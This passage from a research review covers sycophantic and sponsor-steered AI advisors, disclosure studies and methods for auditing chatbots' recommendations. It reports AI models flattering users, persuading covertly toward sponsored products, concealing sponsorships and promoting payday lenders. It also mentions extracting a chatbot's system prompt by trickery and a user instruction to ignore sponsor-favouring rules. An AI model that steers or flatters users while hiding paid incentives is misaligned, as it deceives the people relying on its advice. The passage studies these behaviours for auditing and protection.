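Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral AI or a group that used no AI, partly because participants often took "neutral" replies as approval. Their experiments therefore can't show whether flattery made people more stubborn or criticism made them more willing to apologise. In an extra experiment with 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that a single conversation with a flattering AI did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a conversation with a neutral AI did. The two teams did not measure identical outcomes, but criticism probably accounts for a good part of the difference that Cheng and colleagues found.

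On this reading, flattery does harm mainly by leaving mistakes uncorrected. The most flattering chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment left people about where they would have been with no advisor. That does little harm to someone who had nobody to ask, but more to a student who would otherwise have gone to a blunt teacher. The three-week study suggests that flattering chatbots can compete with such people.

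Whether the outcome is an action or something people say about themselves explains less, since the letters in the conflict experiments were a form of action and they differed a lot. The subject of the advice probably matters more. A chatbot can give an investor new information about risk, but in a quarrel it gets one side of the story and has few facts to add. Conlon and Schwardmann did find the same convergence in moral tasks as in others, but their moral tasks involved decisions such as how to split $3 with a stranger, which don't threaten anyone's self-image. They accept that flattery may have stronger effects where identity is at stake.

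### What this leaves open about choosing a degree

None of these experiments followed anyone through choosing a degree. The participants were mostly adults around 40, and in the money tasks they talked to the chatbot for about three minutes. An applicant may be 17 and discuss the same plan for months with a chatbot that remembers it.

A degree is like an investment in some ways, and a chatbot can supply relevant facts such as fees, entry requirements and graduate earnings even while it flatters. But students often treat the choice as part of who they are. "I've always wanted to be a doctor" is therefore harder to question than a view about a savings account, and training on approval gives a chatbot little incentive to question it.

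Even the encouraging result is hard to apply to choosing a college. Two people estimating the same tax bill should converge, but a student who leans towards a small college near home and another who leans towards a big city may both be right, and an advisor that nudged them towards the same middle option would not help them. To measure the effect on college choices, researchers would need to assign applicants at random to more and less agreeable advisors early in the application season, then compare their shortlists, their enrolments and, some years later, how many changed course.

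### Whether flattery helps a sponsor

The operator of an AI advisor could combine flattery with paid steering. Flattery might make the steering more effective, but this is conjecture because no experiment has varied the two separately.

Flattery may make people trust an advisor more. In the donation experiment, people who found their advisor more sycophantic also found it less manipulative, whether it was an AI or a human. A student who feels understood may be less likely to ask who is paying the advisor. An advisor can also flatter the person while steering the choice, for example by telling a student who leans towards University A that someone so ambitious belongs at University B. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), models told to sell used personalised appeals far more often for sponsored products than for others.

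The closest evidence only partly supports the idea. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), 616 people either talked aloud with GPT-4o about feminism or, in a control group, recorded their own views. The researchers told some versions of the model to maintain that feminism had gone too far and others that it had not gone far enough. Both kinds moved opinions toward their assigned position, by 0.38 and 0.96 points on an 11-point scale. Sycophancy was not associated with how far opinions moved, but people in sycophantic conversations felt that the AI agreed with them more and found it more persuasive. The association between sycophancy and feeling agreed with was strongest when the model had been assigned a position.

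Flattery may thus hide the steering without strengthening it. The study can't establish even that, because only about 40 of the 452 conversations were non-sycophantic and the researchers did not assign the flattery at random. Conlon and Schwardmann's results also count against a strong effect. In their data, flattering language predicted people's choices less well than the balance of arguments did, and extra support did not make opposing points more effective.

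Flattery could even protect some students. If a student clearly prefers A, a chatbot's habit of agreeing may counteract the sponsor's instruction to promote B, although in the flight experiment models often raised the sponsored option after the customer had chosen another. The danger is greatest for a student who already leans towards B, because the habit of agreeing and the sponsor's instruction then both lead the chatbot to recommend B, and nothing in its instructions or training prompts it to mention the loan.

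An experiment could test the conjecture with four versions of one advisor: neutral, flattering, sponsored, and both flattering and sponsored. If sponsorship alone moved ten students in a hundred to B and flattery alone moved none, the two together would have to move clearly more than ten to support the conjecture. Because the experiment compares two differences, it would need about four times as many participants as a test of sponsorship alone to detect an effect of the same size.

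## Whether people notice paid steering and whether disclosure protects them

The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is to tell the client about it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observed in *The Limits of Transparency* that virtually all policies on such conflicts include disclosure. Disclosure is cheap and lets advisors carry on with their business much as before.

Suppose an advisor steers a student from University A to University B because B pays the advisor more. For disclosure to protect the student, the student must notice it, understand that the payment could have affected the advice, and trust the advice less by about the right amount. If the advisor exaggerated only slightly, a student who ignores everything it said may lose as much as one who believes all of it. The student also needs another source of advice and must feel free to use it. Disclosure must also not make the advice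 worse.

### Noticing paid recommendations

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, built a chatbot that worked product mentions into its answers, matching them to the user's interests and the conversation's topic. They gave 179 people a version with no ads, unlabelled ads or labelled ads. Even with labels, 49% did not notice any ads. Participants often noticed the product mentions but didn't necessarily think of them as advertising. They rated answers with unlabelled ads as more credible and helpful than answers without ads, but once they learned about the ads, they found the practice manipulative and intrusive.

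Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured people's choices in a much larger experiment, reported in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 regular e-book readers in the US to pick a free book from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. The software randomly selected one in five of the books it showed to treat as sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time.

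| Condition | How the system promoted sponsored books | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Put them at the top of the results | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chat placement | Showed them first, with neutral descriptions | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chat persuasion | Showed them first and told the model to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Persuasion with labels | The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
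| Concealed persuasion | Told the model to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Replacing the search page with a chat did not significantly change the share of sponsored choices. That share more than doubled when the model was told to persuade people, with similar results across all five models tested, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. When the model had to hide its intent, it persuaded fewer people, but still far more than placement alone did.

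Sponsored choices were 5.7 percentage points lower with labels and a warning, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment was designed to detect differences of about ten points, and its results are compatible with anything from a drop of about 12 points to a rise of about one. The labelled version also ran two weeks after the unlabelled one, with newly recruited participants. Labels may help somewhat, but even a 12-point drop would leave sponsored choices more than 20 points above the level for placement alone.

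The conversations suggest why the labels did so little. The models wrote about 67 more words on a sponsored book than on an unsponsored one. They also tended to add caveats to the unsponsored books or describe them flatly, and these two habits were better predictors of people choosing a sponsored book than any form of praise. Neither habit was varied experimentally, so they may not have caused the choices. A label on a sponsored book can't alert readers that the model is describing the unsponsored ones less favorably. When sponsored books were labelled, the models used nearly the same techniques and occasionally presented the sponsorship as a sign of quality.

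Salvi and colleagues asked participants whether they had noticed any bias or promotion. Those who had were asked which books they thought the system had favoured, and their detection score was the share of those books that were actually sponsored. Everyone else scored zero. Under open persuasion, only 22.3% noticed any bias, but 80.1% of the books they identified were sponsored. The average score was 17.9%, mainly because most people noticed no bias at all.

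The score of 35.1% in the labelled condition is harder to interpret because a participant who read a "Sponsored" label but didn't conclude that the chatbot was biased would score zero. The figure therefore doesn't mean that two-thirds of people overlooked the labels.

Participants could then keep their book or exchange it for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept it, with no significant differences between conditions. The researchers next revealed the purpose of the experiment and which books had been sponsored, and let everyone decide again. The share keeping their book fell by 1.2 points in the search condition, 3.2 points after chat placement and about 5 points in each of the three persuasion conditions. Only about a third of participants had initially kept their book, so a fall of 5 points is equivalent to about one in seven of them changing their minds, although the researchers call these changes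 modest. The fall was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so they had apparently not learned everything that mattered from them.

### From a free e-book to a degree

About two-thirds of the participants preferred a dollar to the book they had chosen, so little depended on their choice. The chatbot drew its suggestions from the closest matches to each request, so a participant it steered probably got a book almost as suitable as the alternatives. The researchers also asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere. Someone choosing a university can compare fees, visit the campus and talk to parents or teachers, which should weaken the effect of a chatbot's sales pitch. A sponsored option that is plainly worse, like the flight at twice the price, should also be easier to reject.

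Other differences could make steering more effective for degrees than for books. Regular readers know what they like in a book, but most applicants have never taken a degree and can't judge one by its description. The experiment assigned sponsorship at random, whereas a real university could pay to reach the students most likely to be receptive. Participants had a single session, but a student may consult the same chatbot for months, which Salvi and colleagues note could build trust or suspicion.

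Choosing an e-book is probably more like shortlisting universities than making the final choice. Students can add a university to a list without committing to it, and few will investigate one that a chatbot described in a single flat sentence. For loans, the similarity depends largely on how much time the borrower has. Someone who needs rent money by Friday may take the first offer, while someone buying a house has weeks to compare lenders. The experiment covered only e-books, so its 61.2% figure is not a forecast for university or loan decisions.

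### Understanding what the payment means

US officials have tested disclosure of commissions in one high-stakes decision, taking out a mortgage. Mortgage lenders used to pay brokers extra for arranging loans at higher interest rates than the lenders would have accepted. In 2002 the Department of Housing and Urban Development proposed that brokers disclose these payments to borrowers.

Lacko and Pappalardo (2004), in *The Effect of Mortgage Broker Compensation Disclosures on Consumers and Competition*, tested for the Federal Trade Commission whether disclosing a broker's payment helps customers compare loans. They showed about 500 recent mortgage customers the costs of two invented loans and asked which was cheaper. Some customers also saw the broker's payment for the cheaper loan. About 90% of customers answered correctly without the disclosure, compared with 63% to 72% with it, depending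 on the wording. When the two loans cost the same, at least 95% recognised this without the disclosure, but only about half did with it. Most of those who got it wrong thought the loan with the disclosed payment cost more.

These borrowers noticed the disclosure, but their reaction to it could have cost them money. Part of the problem was that the proposed rule applied only to brokers. A bank that lent directly could earn as much from the same loan without disclosing anything, so its loan looked cheaper. Similarly, an AI advisor that discloses its commissions could lose users to a rival that earns the same commissions without disclosing them.

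The Federal Reserve then tried to find better wording. Macro International's *Consumer Testing of Mortgage Broker Disclosures* (2008) describes 35 interviews in which borrowers read an agreement from a fictional broker. The testers revised the agreement between rounds. The borrowers understood how much the broker would earn and that they would pay for it. But most did not understand that a payment from the lender gave the broker a reason to offer a higher interest rate. Many had assumed that brokers worked in their interest, and some thought the lender set the rate from the borrower's credit record alone.

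Students could misunderstand a chatbot in a similar way. Someone who reads that B pays a commission of 4,500 may assume the commission just covers the service's costs and the recommendation comes from a neutral comparison of grades and courses. They would see the problem only if they knew that the operator can influence which universities the model recommends.

According to the Federal Reserve Board's *Truth in Lending* (2010), the board withdrew the mortgage proposal partly because of these interviews. It feared that the disclosures would confuse borrowers and make their decisions worse.

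### Discounting by the right amount

A client who understands an advisor's conflict of interest still has to guess how far it has distorted the advice. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005) studied this problem with jars of coins in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*. Cain's dissertation of the same name describes the experiment in detail.

The 147 student participants acted as either advisors or clients. Advisors examined each jar closely and knew it contained between $10 and $30. Clients saw it for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an advisor's suggestion and guessed the value, earning more if they were accurate. Some advisors also earned more when their client was accurate. The others earned more when their client guessed high, and the researchers disclosed this incentive to only half of the groups with these advisors.

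The jars held $18.16 on average. Advisors paid for accuracy suggested $16.48, those with a hidden conflict $20.16 and those with a disclosed conflict $24.16. Advisors' suggestions exceeded their own private estimates by $3.32 when the conflict was hidden and by more than $7 when it was disclosed. Clients who learned of the conflict had to subtract $4 more from the advice than uninformed clients did, just to be no worse off. Cain and colleagues concluded that clients generally discounted the advice too little.

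They offer two explanations for the advisors' behaviour. Advisors may exaggerate more because they expect clients to discount their advice, and they may feel less guilty about misleading someone who has been warned. In a follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect*, Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2011) examined both explanations.

An AI model may not react this way. In the e-book experiment, the labels hardly changed how the models promoted sponsored books. But if labels reduced the income from sponsored recommendations, the advisor's operator could compensate by telling the model to promote sponsored options more aggressively.

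Warnings may fail even when they reveal the direction of the bias. In another experiment, Cain and Don Moore asked 112 students to estimate quantities such as the population of the United States, after showing them a figure that was 50% too high or too low. They warned some students that whoever supplied the figure wanted an answer that was too high, or too low. The figures strongly influenced the students' answers, and the warnings made no significant difference.

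Disclosure can increase trust. Sah, Malaviya and Thompson (2018), in *Conflict of interest disclosure as an expertise cue*, found that readers may take a blogger's disclosure as a sign of expertise and be more persuaded by the blogger. The effect was weaker when readers thought carefully about the disclosure. A student might likewise assume that an "official partner" of a university knows it especially well, which could be true without making the recommendation less biased.

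### Feeling free to refuse

Clients may follow advice they distrust because refusing it is awkward. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain paired strangers as advisor and chooser. The chooser picked between two lotteries for small prizes, the first of which 98% of people had preferred in a pre-test. In the main comparison, the advisor won something only if the chooser picked the second. Without disclosure, 42% of choosers took the second lottery, compared with 76% when advisors had to state in writing that they would benefit from that choice.

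The choosers who received the disclosure trusted the advice less, but felt more pressure to help the advisor and more discomfort about saying no. The gap remained among people whose advisor had recommended the worse lottery, so worse advice doesn't explain the result. In a second experiment with larger prizes, the shares were 30% and 75%.

People felt less pressure to follow the advice when someone other than the advisor disclosed the conflict of interest. In a third experiment, 75% took the worse lottery after the advisor disclosed the conflict, but only 53% did when the researchers disclosed it privately. The share also fell when people could reconsider alone. When the advisor disclosed the conflict and then watched the choice, 71% took the worse lottery, compared with 41% once the advisor had left and the choosers could change their minds.

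Sah, Loewenstein and Cain's *Insinuation Anxiety* found that after an advisor discloses a conflict of interest, clients worry that refusing the advice will look like an accusation of bias. The worry arose whether the conflict was large or small, but it was weaker when an outside source made the disclosure.

These findings may apply more to education agents than to chatbots, because a student can close a chat window without offending anyone and is unlikely to feel sorry for the company that owns it. But privacy did not entirely remove the effect in the lottery experiments. Among people who decided after the advisor had left, 42% took the worse lottery with disclosure and 12% without it. These people had met the advisor and knew that the advisor would get no prize if they refused. A chatbot might create milder pressure of the same kind with a message such as "commissions keep this service free",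 which could sound like a request for support.

The freedom to refuse is of little use to someone who has no alternative. The Federal Reserve Board found that many borrowers shopped around very little and relied on one broker or lender because they trusted them. A student can ask a second chatbot the same question in a minute, which is much easier than finding a second mortgage broker, but this helps only if the second chatbot has different sponsors or none.

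### When disclosure has helped

Disclosure has worked better when advisors could avoid the conflict of interest. In *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014), advisors helped clients estimate the number of filled dots in a grid. In the first experiment, every advisor earned more if the client guessed too high, and disclosure again led to more biased advice. In the second, advisors could choose between that incentive and being paid for their client's accuracy. The share who accepted the conflict was 63% when their choice would stay secret and 33% when they had to disclose it. With disclosure, the share of clients who gave an accurate estimate rose from 14% to 35%.

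A third experiment, with 248 university alumni as advisors, had similar results. Without disclosure, 39% of them accepted the conflict of interest, compared with 23% when disclosure was voluntary and 16% when it was compulsory. In the voluntary condition, however, the researchers told clients if an advisor had chosen not to disclose. Without such a notice, a client might not realise that a disclosure was missing.

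In these experiments, disclosure worked mainly by changing what advisors agreed to accept, so clients did not need to be good at discounting biased advice. With an AI advisor, the operator decides whether to take commissions. A company that must publish them might prefer to advertise that it takes none, or it might decide that the money is worth the embarrassment. In the second experiment, advisors who accepted the conflict of interest earned more on average than those who refused, and most of those who refused gave ethical reasons, which a company with shareholders may find less compelling.

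Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, are sceptical of positive results on disclosure in general. They argue that disclosure works best in experiments that make it unrealistically clear that the advisor is lying on purpose. Real advisors are often biased without realising it, and their clients have much less reason to be suspicious. This objection is weaker against the finding that advisors avoid conflicts they would have to disclose, because that finding doesn't depend on clients spotting a lie.

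Competition might also keep advisors honest. In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, Deck and Tracy ran another coin-jar experiment, this time with advisors who had a reputation to protect. They warn that mandatory disclosure can make the problem worse, and suggest that it may be unnecessary when advisors compete for clients. But competition protects clients poorly if it takes them years to tell good advice from bad.

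### More promising forms of disclosure

One improvement would be to state how much the advisor earns from each option. The mortgage interviews suggest that people can understand such a figure, and the Federal Trade Commission's experiment shows that giving it for only one option can mislead them. Neither mortgage test showed people the payments on both options, so this version still needs testing. It could also mislead students into avoiding the university that pays the advisor more, even when it suits them better.

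An advisor could instead be required to show the best option that pays it nothing, in as much detail as the sponsored one. This would counter the flat descriptions and caveats that predicted sponsored choices in the e-book experiment. The mortgage research indirectly supports this approach. When customers saw the two loans' costs but not the broker's payment, 85% to 94% chose the cheaper loan. In a later study, Lacko and Pappalardo found that redesigned forms helped people recognise what a loan would cost them. People seem to make better use of information about their own costs than about the advisor's income. However, universities are harder to compare than loans, and an operator could pick a weak unsponsored option to make the sponsored one look good.

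The lottery experiments support giving people time to reconsider and having someone other than the advisor disclose the payment. For example, before students start their applications, a school could give them a list of AI advisors that take commissions. An advisor should also answer truthfully when a user asks who is paying. In the chatbot study by Tang and colleagues, very few participants clicked on the disclosure, but several asked the chatbot about the ads. Truthful answers would improve on the flight experiment, where models often failed to mention the sponsorship, but they help only people who already suspect something.

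Informing regulators avoids many of these problems, because officials can compare thousands of recommendations and don't have to resist a sales pitch while making their own decision. But none of these experiments tested disclosure to regulators.

In the mortgage case, a regulator acted on information that borrowers struggled to use. Consumer advocates told the Federal Reserve Board about the payments to brokers at hearings in 2006. After its attempt at disclosure failed, the board banned lenders from basing brokers' pay on a loan's interest rate or other terms, except the amount borrowed. The ban took effect in April 2011, almost five years after the hearings.

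## Testing an AI advisor from outside with matched requests

The Federal Reserve Board could act against payments to mortgage brokers because it knew lenders were making them. Outsiders may not know who pays the company that runs an AI advisor or what the advisor's system prompt contains, but they can ask the advisor questions and study its answers. In a paired test, an auditor sends requests that differ in only one feature and compares the answers. If the advisor recommends a university more often when that university is a sponsor, and nothing else differs, the sponsorship caused the difference.

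### Testers who posed as clients

Economists have tested human advisors in a similar way. For *The Market for Financial Advice* (2012), Mullainathan, Noeth and Schoar sent trained testers with different investment portfolios to financial advisors. Some portfolios reflected a mistake that advisors could profit from, such as moving money into whatever had recently gone up (chasing returns). Others, such as a portfolio of index funds with very low fees, went against the advisors' financial interests.

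The advisors did not correct their clients' mistakes, and they often reinforced mistakes that earned the advisors money. They encouraged clients to chase returns and pushed actively managed funds with higher fees, even when the client already had a well-diversified, low-cost portfolio.

The clients with index funds are the most informative, because an advisor who only wanted to please them would have told them to leave their money where it was. Because the testers brought different portfolios, the researchers could tell flattery from self-interest. The study is weaker evidence about the advisors' motives, since the testers varied the portfolios but not the advisors' pay. An advisor who sincerely believed in active funds might have given the same advice.

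### Preparing the requests

AI advice on universities is easy to audit on a large scale. In *Where Should I Study?*, Shailya, Mishra and colleagues (2025) invented 360 users who differed in gender, nationality and economic status, and collected over 25,000 recommendations from three open models. The models favoured universities in the Global North and often followed gender stereotypes. An auditor looking for steering or flattery would instead keep the student the same and vary the payment or the student's stated preference.

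Suppose the auditor wants to know whether a study advisor steers students to University B. The auditor first writes student profiles that give grades, subject, budget, home region and any constraint, such as a sick parent. Each profile also needs scripted answers to the advisor's follow-up questions, because a tester who improvises will end up comparing two different conversations. Such questions were common in *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, an audit of shopping advice by Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026), where ChatGPT asked a clarifying question in 82% of the answers that recommended a product, and Gemini in 94%.

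Before sending any requests, the auditor also has to decide which universities suit each student, because after seeing the advisor's answers it is too easy to find reasons why the sponsored university was a poor choice. A few experienced counsellors could make these decisions, provided they don't know which universities pay. Where they disagree about a student, the auditor can still use that profile to test whether sponsorship changes the recommendation, but not whether the advisor left out a better university.

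The two versions of a request should match word for word except for the feature under test. Adding "I'm leaning towards B", for example, also makes the message longer and mentions B once more, so the other version needs a sentence of similar length that names both universities. The advisor may also tend to pick whichever university comes first, so the auditor should put A first in half of the trials.

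Each trial needs a new conversation, because an advisor that has already recommended B may stick to it. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues used a fresh browser profile and a logged-out session for every query to ChatGPT or Gemini. They asked each of their 117 questions three times, and the answers varied a lot. On average, two ChatGPT answers to the same question shared only 18% of their recommended products. The true overlap is somewhat higher, because the researchers counted "iPhone 14" and "Apple iPhone 14" as different products, but one answer is still a poor guide to what the next student will hear.

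Tests that use only fresh conversations may underestimate flattery. Real students may have months of history with a chatbot, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that a user profile increased inappropriate agreement. An auditor could add a separate set of trials in which every account has the same invented history.

The two versions also have to run at the same time. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) compared tests of one ChatGPT-5 developer endpoint from August and October 2025. In August, bad behaviour such as reinforcing a user's delusions was about ten times as common as good behaviour such as pushing back. In October the ratio was roughly reversed. An auditor who had run the sponsored trials in August and the unsponsored ones in October would have mistaken the effect of an update for an effect of sponsorship.

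Finally, someone has to score the answers without knowing which version of the request produced them. The scorer needs a rule for what counts as a recommendation. ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79% of the shopping answers that recommended a product, and Gemini in 7%, so counting only such phrases would miss most of Gemini's recommendations. Counting the first university on a list as the recommendation could also be wrong, because the list may be alphabetical.

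### When a stated preference is useful information

A student's own wishes are evidence about which university will suit them, so a test for flattery works only if the stated leaning contains no information that should change the recommendation.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, treat the problem as one of updating beliefs. Suppose an advisor thinks there is a 50% chance that B suits the student, and students are twice as likely to lean towards a university that suits them as towards one that doesn't. If the student then mentions leaning towards B, Bayes' rule moves the odds from 1:1 to 2:1, so the advisor's estimate should rise to 67%. Staying at 50% would ignore the evidence, and going to 90% would overreact to it. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) similarly defines factual sycophancy as moving further towards the user's belief than the evidence justifies.

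Atwell and colleagues separate sycophancy from an ordinary response to someone's opinion by asking a model for a probability under three conditions: nobody gives an opinion, an unnamed person predicts a certain outcome, or the user makes the same prediction. If the model's estimate shifts more for the user than for the unnamed person, the extra shift is a sign of sycophancy. They found sycophantic shifts in several models on tasks such as forecasting how a conversation would end.

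This control works less well for choosing a degree, because a student knows far more than a stranger about what the student enjoys, whereas a user probably knows no more than a stranger about how someone else's conversation will end. An auditor can get round this by having the student give a plainly irrelevant reason, such as "I haven't looked into either of them yet, but I'm leaning towards B because its brochure was on top of the pile." The profile already contains everything that matters, so a good advisor should give the same recommendation whichever brochure was on top.

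The auditor should also check that the advisor responds to good reasons. If the student says, "I'm leaning towards B because I need to live at home and look after my father", and only B is nearby, the recommendation should change. An advisor that ignored everything students said would show no leaning effect but would be useless. According to *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, sycophancy and useful updating rely on partly overlapping components inside models, so a developer who suppresses one may weaken the other.

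### Four measures and a worked example

The sponsorship effect is the change in how often the advisor recommends an option when that option is sponsored, all else equal. The leaning effect is the change in how often it recommends a plan when the user favours that plan. Two further measures show what the advisor leaves out. All the results below are invented and assume 200 trials for each version of the request, or "arm".

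| Measure | How to calculate it | Invented result |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsorship effect | Share of answers recommending B when it is sponsored, minus the share when it isn't | 62% − 41% = 21 points |
| Leaning effect | Share of answers endorsing a plan when the user favours it, minus the share when the user doesn't | 78% − 44% = 34 points |
| Omission of better unpaid options | Share of answers that leave out a better match that pays nothing | 29% when B is sponsored, 15% when it isn't |
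| Concealment rate | Of the answers that mention a sponsored option, the share that don't disclose the sponsorship | 105 of 150 = 70% |

To measure the leaning effect, the auditor has to specify whether a student who "doesn't favour it" is neutral or leans the other way. Conlon and Schwardmann compared opposite leanings. That usually gives a bigger gap than comparing with a neutral student, because the advisor can move in both directions. Two audits that report "34 points" may have found different amounts of flattery if they used different baselines.

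The concealment rate counts every answer that doesn't mention the incentive, whatever the reason. It also depends on what the scorer sees. If the app displays a "Sponsored" label beside the answer, a scorer who sees only the model's text will record a concealment even though the app showed the user the label.

Chance could explain some of the 21-point sponsorship effect, because the advisor's answers vary from one trial to the next. The usual 95% margin of error for a difference between two percentages is

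1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates and n is the number of trials in each arm. With 0.62, 0.41 and 200, this comes to 0.096, or 9.6 points. The true effect is therefore probably somewhere between 11 and 31 points, and luck is a poor explanation for it. For the leaning effect, the same formula gives 34 points plus or minus 9.

Smaller effects need many more trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of size d, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, an auditor needs roughly

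n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p)/d²

trials in each arm, where p is the typical rate. For a gap of 10 points near 50%, that is about 392 trials per arm. Halving the gap to 5 points quadruples the number to 1,568. With only 200 trials per arm, the auditor would miss a real 10-point effect about half the time, so a company couldn't fairly describe a small test that found nothing as a clean bill of health.

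These formulas assume that the trials are independent. If an auditor uses ten profiles and runs each one 20 times per arm, the result may be precise for those ten invented students but misleading about everyone else. The advisor might steer only students who are applying to business courses, and two of the ten profiles might happen to be business applicants. It is usually better to write more profiles and repeat each one only a few times.

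An auditor who checks many universities will also get false alarms. If an honest advisor has 20 partners and the auditor tests each one at the 5% level, about one will look favoured by chance. The auditor can apply a stricter threshold, or use the first round to identify universities that look favoured and then run new trials on those.

### When the auditor cannot assign the sponsorship

Wu and colleagues wrote the system prompt for their flight-booking scenarios, so they could pick the sponsoring airline at random. On a commercial product, normally only the operator can do that. Outsiders can still test a live product for flattery with a randomised experiment, because they control what the user says. Their evidence on paid steering will usually be less direct.

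Testers can match each partner university with a non-partner that has similar fees, entry requirements, courses and reputation, and then see which one the advisor recommends to the same students. A consistent gap in the partners' favour would show that the advisor prefers them to universities that look equivalent on paper, but not that money is the reason. Partners may send the operator fuller course data, for example, so the model can describe them in more detail.

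Testers can also compare the product with the same model without the operator's instructions. If the bare model recommends University A and the product recommends University B, something the operator added has changed the advice. That could be an instruction to favour partners, but it could also be a more recent database or a rule against suggesting universities that are unlikely to admit the student.

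The auditor can combine the two comparisons. Suppose the product recommends partner B in 55% of trials and the bare model does so in 40%, while the product recommends a matched non-partner in 33% and the bare model does so in 38%. B has gained 15 points and the non-partner has lost 5, a difference of 20 points. A change that helps or harms both universities equally would cancel out, so the operator must have added something that favours B. The margin of error is about 13 points if each percentage comes from 200 separate trials, wider than before because the calculation uses four uncertain percentages instead of two.

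Sometimes an auditor can build a copy of the product. In *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*, Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) suggest extracting a chatbot's system prompt, if necessary by tricking the chatbot into revealing it, and giving that prompt to a publicly available model. They consider the tutoring chatbot Khanmigo a good candidate because its underlying model is publicly known and its prompt may be extractable.

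If an extracted prompt contained a line about partner institutions, the auditor could delete that line, rerun the trials and measure the line's effect. The result would be strong evidence about the auditor's copy of the advisor but weaker evidence about the product, which may also use a catalogue, a search tool or a second set of instructions that the auditor never found.

A new partnership gives outsiders another way to test whether payment affects recommendations. If an auditor has been sending the same requests every week and B's share jumps when it becomes a partner, while the shares of similar non-partners stay level, payment is a likely explanation. The comparison with non-partners is essential because models change often. Even then, the partnership may also have given the system B's course data, and only someone with access to the operator's records could tell whether the data or the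 payment caused the jump.

### How scoring errors can hide steering

Auditors usually need software to score thousands of answers, and its errors can go unnoticed. Andreas Maier and four colleagues discovered this when they repeated the flight study for *Just Ask for a Table* in May 2026. They ran the study's four main experiments on ten open-weight models, which anyone can download, and on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, with 100 trials per model in each experiment. For the flight experiments, an AI judge read each reply and recorded details such as whether the reply recommended the sponsored flight.

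The team worked from the study's published description, which left out some scoring details. This led to three errors, none of which produced an error message.

- The judge had a limit of 64 tokens (word fragments) for each verdict. A judge that reasons before answering used them all up and returned nothing, and the software recorded "unclear". The models seemed to recommend the sponsored flight in 4.7% of trials, when the original results had led the team to expect about 65%.
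- Some models put their answer to the customer in a field meant for their reasoning. The software saved an empty reply and never scored it.
- The judge could read the models' reasoning as well as their answers. The reasoning repeated the words "Sponsoring Partners" from the system prompt, and the judge counted this as telling the customer. The measured concealment rate was 3%, compared with about 96% in the original study.

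All three errors made the models look more honest than they were. The team found them because its figures differed from published ones. Someone auditing a new product has no published figures to compare with, and might wrongly report that the advisor hardly ever steers. An auditor can catch most errors of this kind by giving the judge replies whose correct labels are known, counting the blank and "unclear" verdicts, and reading a sample from each arm by hand.

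Even without such faults, AI judges can score the same replies differently. Andreas Maier and colleagues had three AI judges score 1,000 replies. The share scored as recommending the sponsored flight was 47% with GPT-4o, 65% with gpt-oss-120b and 71% with GPT-4o mini. The share scored as concealing the sponsorship was 33% with GPT-4o and 34% with GPT-4o mini, but only 5% with gpt-oss-120b. Human scorers aren't necessarily more consistent. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, two research assistants graded every reply, and each agreed more with an AI judge than with the other assistant.

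A paired test is less vulnerable to the judge's errors than a single percentage. Suppose a judge correctly spots 90% of the answers that recommend B and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If these error rates are the same in both arms, a true gap of 21 points shrinks to (0.9 − 0.1) × 21, or about 17 points, and a true gap of zero stays at zero on average. The result can mislead if mistakes are more common in one arm, which might happen if the judge sees "sponsored" in one set of answers and becomes stricter. The auditor should therefore remove such words before scoring recommendations, and score disclosure separately.

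The main finding of the flight study held up after the team corrected its software. The ten open models recommended the expensive sponsored flight in 17% to 81% of trials, and all ten did so more often for well-off customers. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, raising the customer's wealth from $500 to $200,000 increased sponsored recommendations by about 80 percentage points, while raising the commission from 1% to 20% changed them by at most 7 points.

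The team's baseline result for GPT-3.5 Turbo is probably further from the original than it looks from the reported figures of 0.81 and 0.86. The team's 0.81 measures the tendency to recommend the sponsored flight in log-odds, which corresponds to a probability of 69%. The original 0.86 appears to be a probability already, so the proper comparison is probably 69% with 86%.

The most alarming result concerns people in financial distress. GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o were scored as promoting payday lenders in 200 of 200 trials, and the ten open models in 958 of 1,000. Software rather than an AI judge scored the replies, by searching for lenders' names and phrases such as "payday loan", so it would also have counted a reply that warned against payday loans. The team read 30 random replies and put the overcount below 2%, but 30 replies are too few to establish that, because even if the software had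 scored all of them correctly, the true error rate could be nearly 10%. The models clearly brought up payday lending almost every time, but how often they recommended it is less certain.

Andreas Maier and colleagues also tested what a customer could do about the steering. They added one of four requests, each no longer than 30 tokens, to the customer's message.

| What the customer asked for | Sponsored flight recommended, ten open models | GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o |
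|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 46.9% | 53.0% |
| Act as my independent travel advisor | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Ignore any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| Put every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0% |

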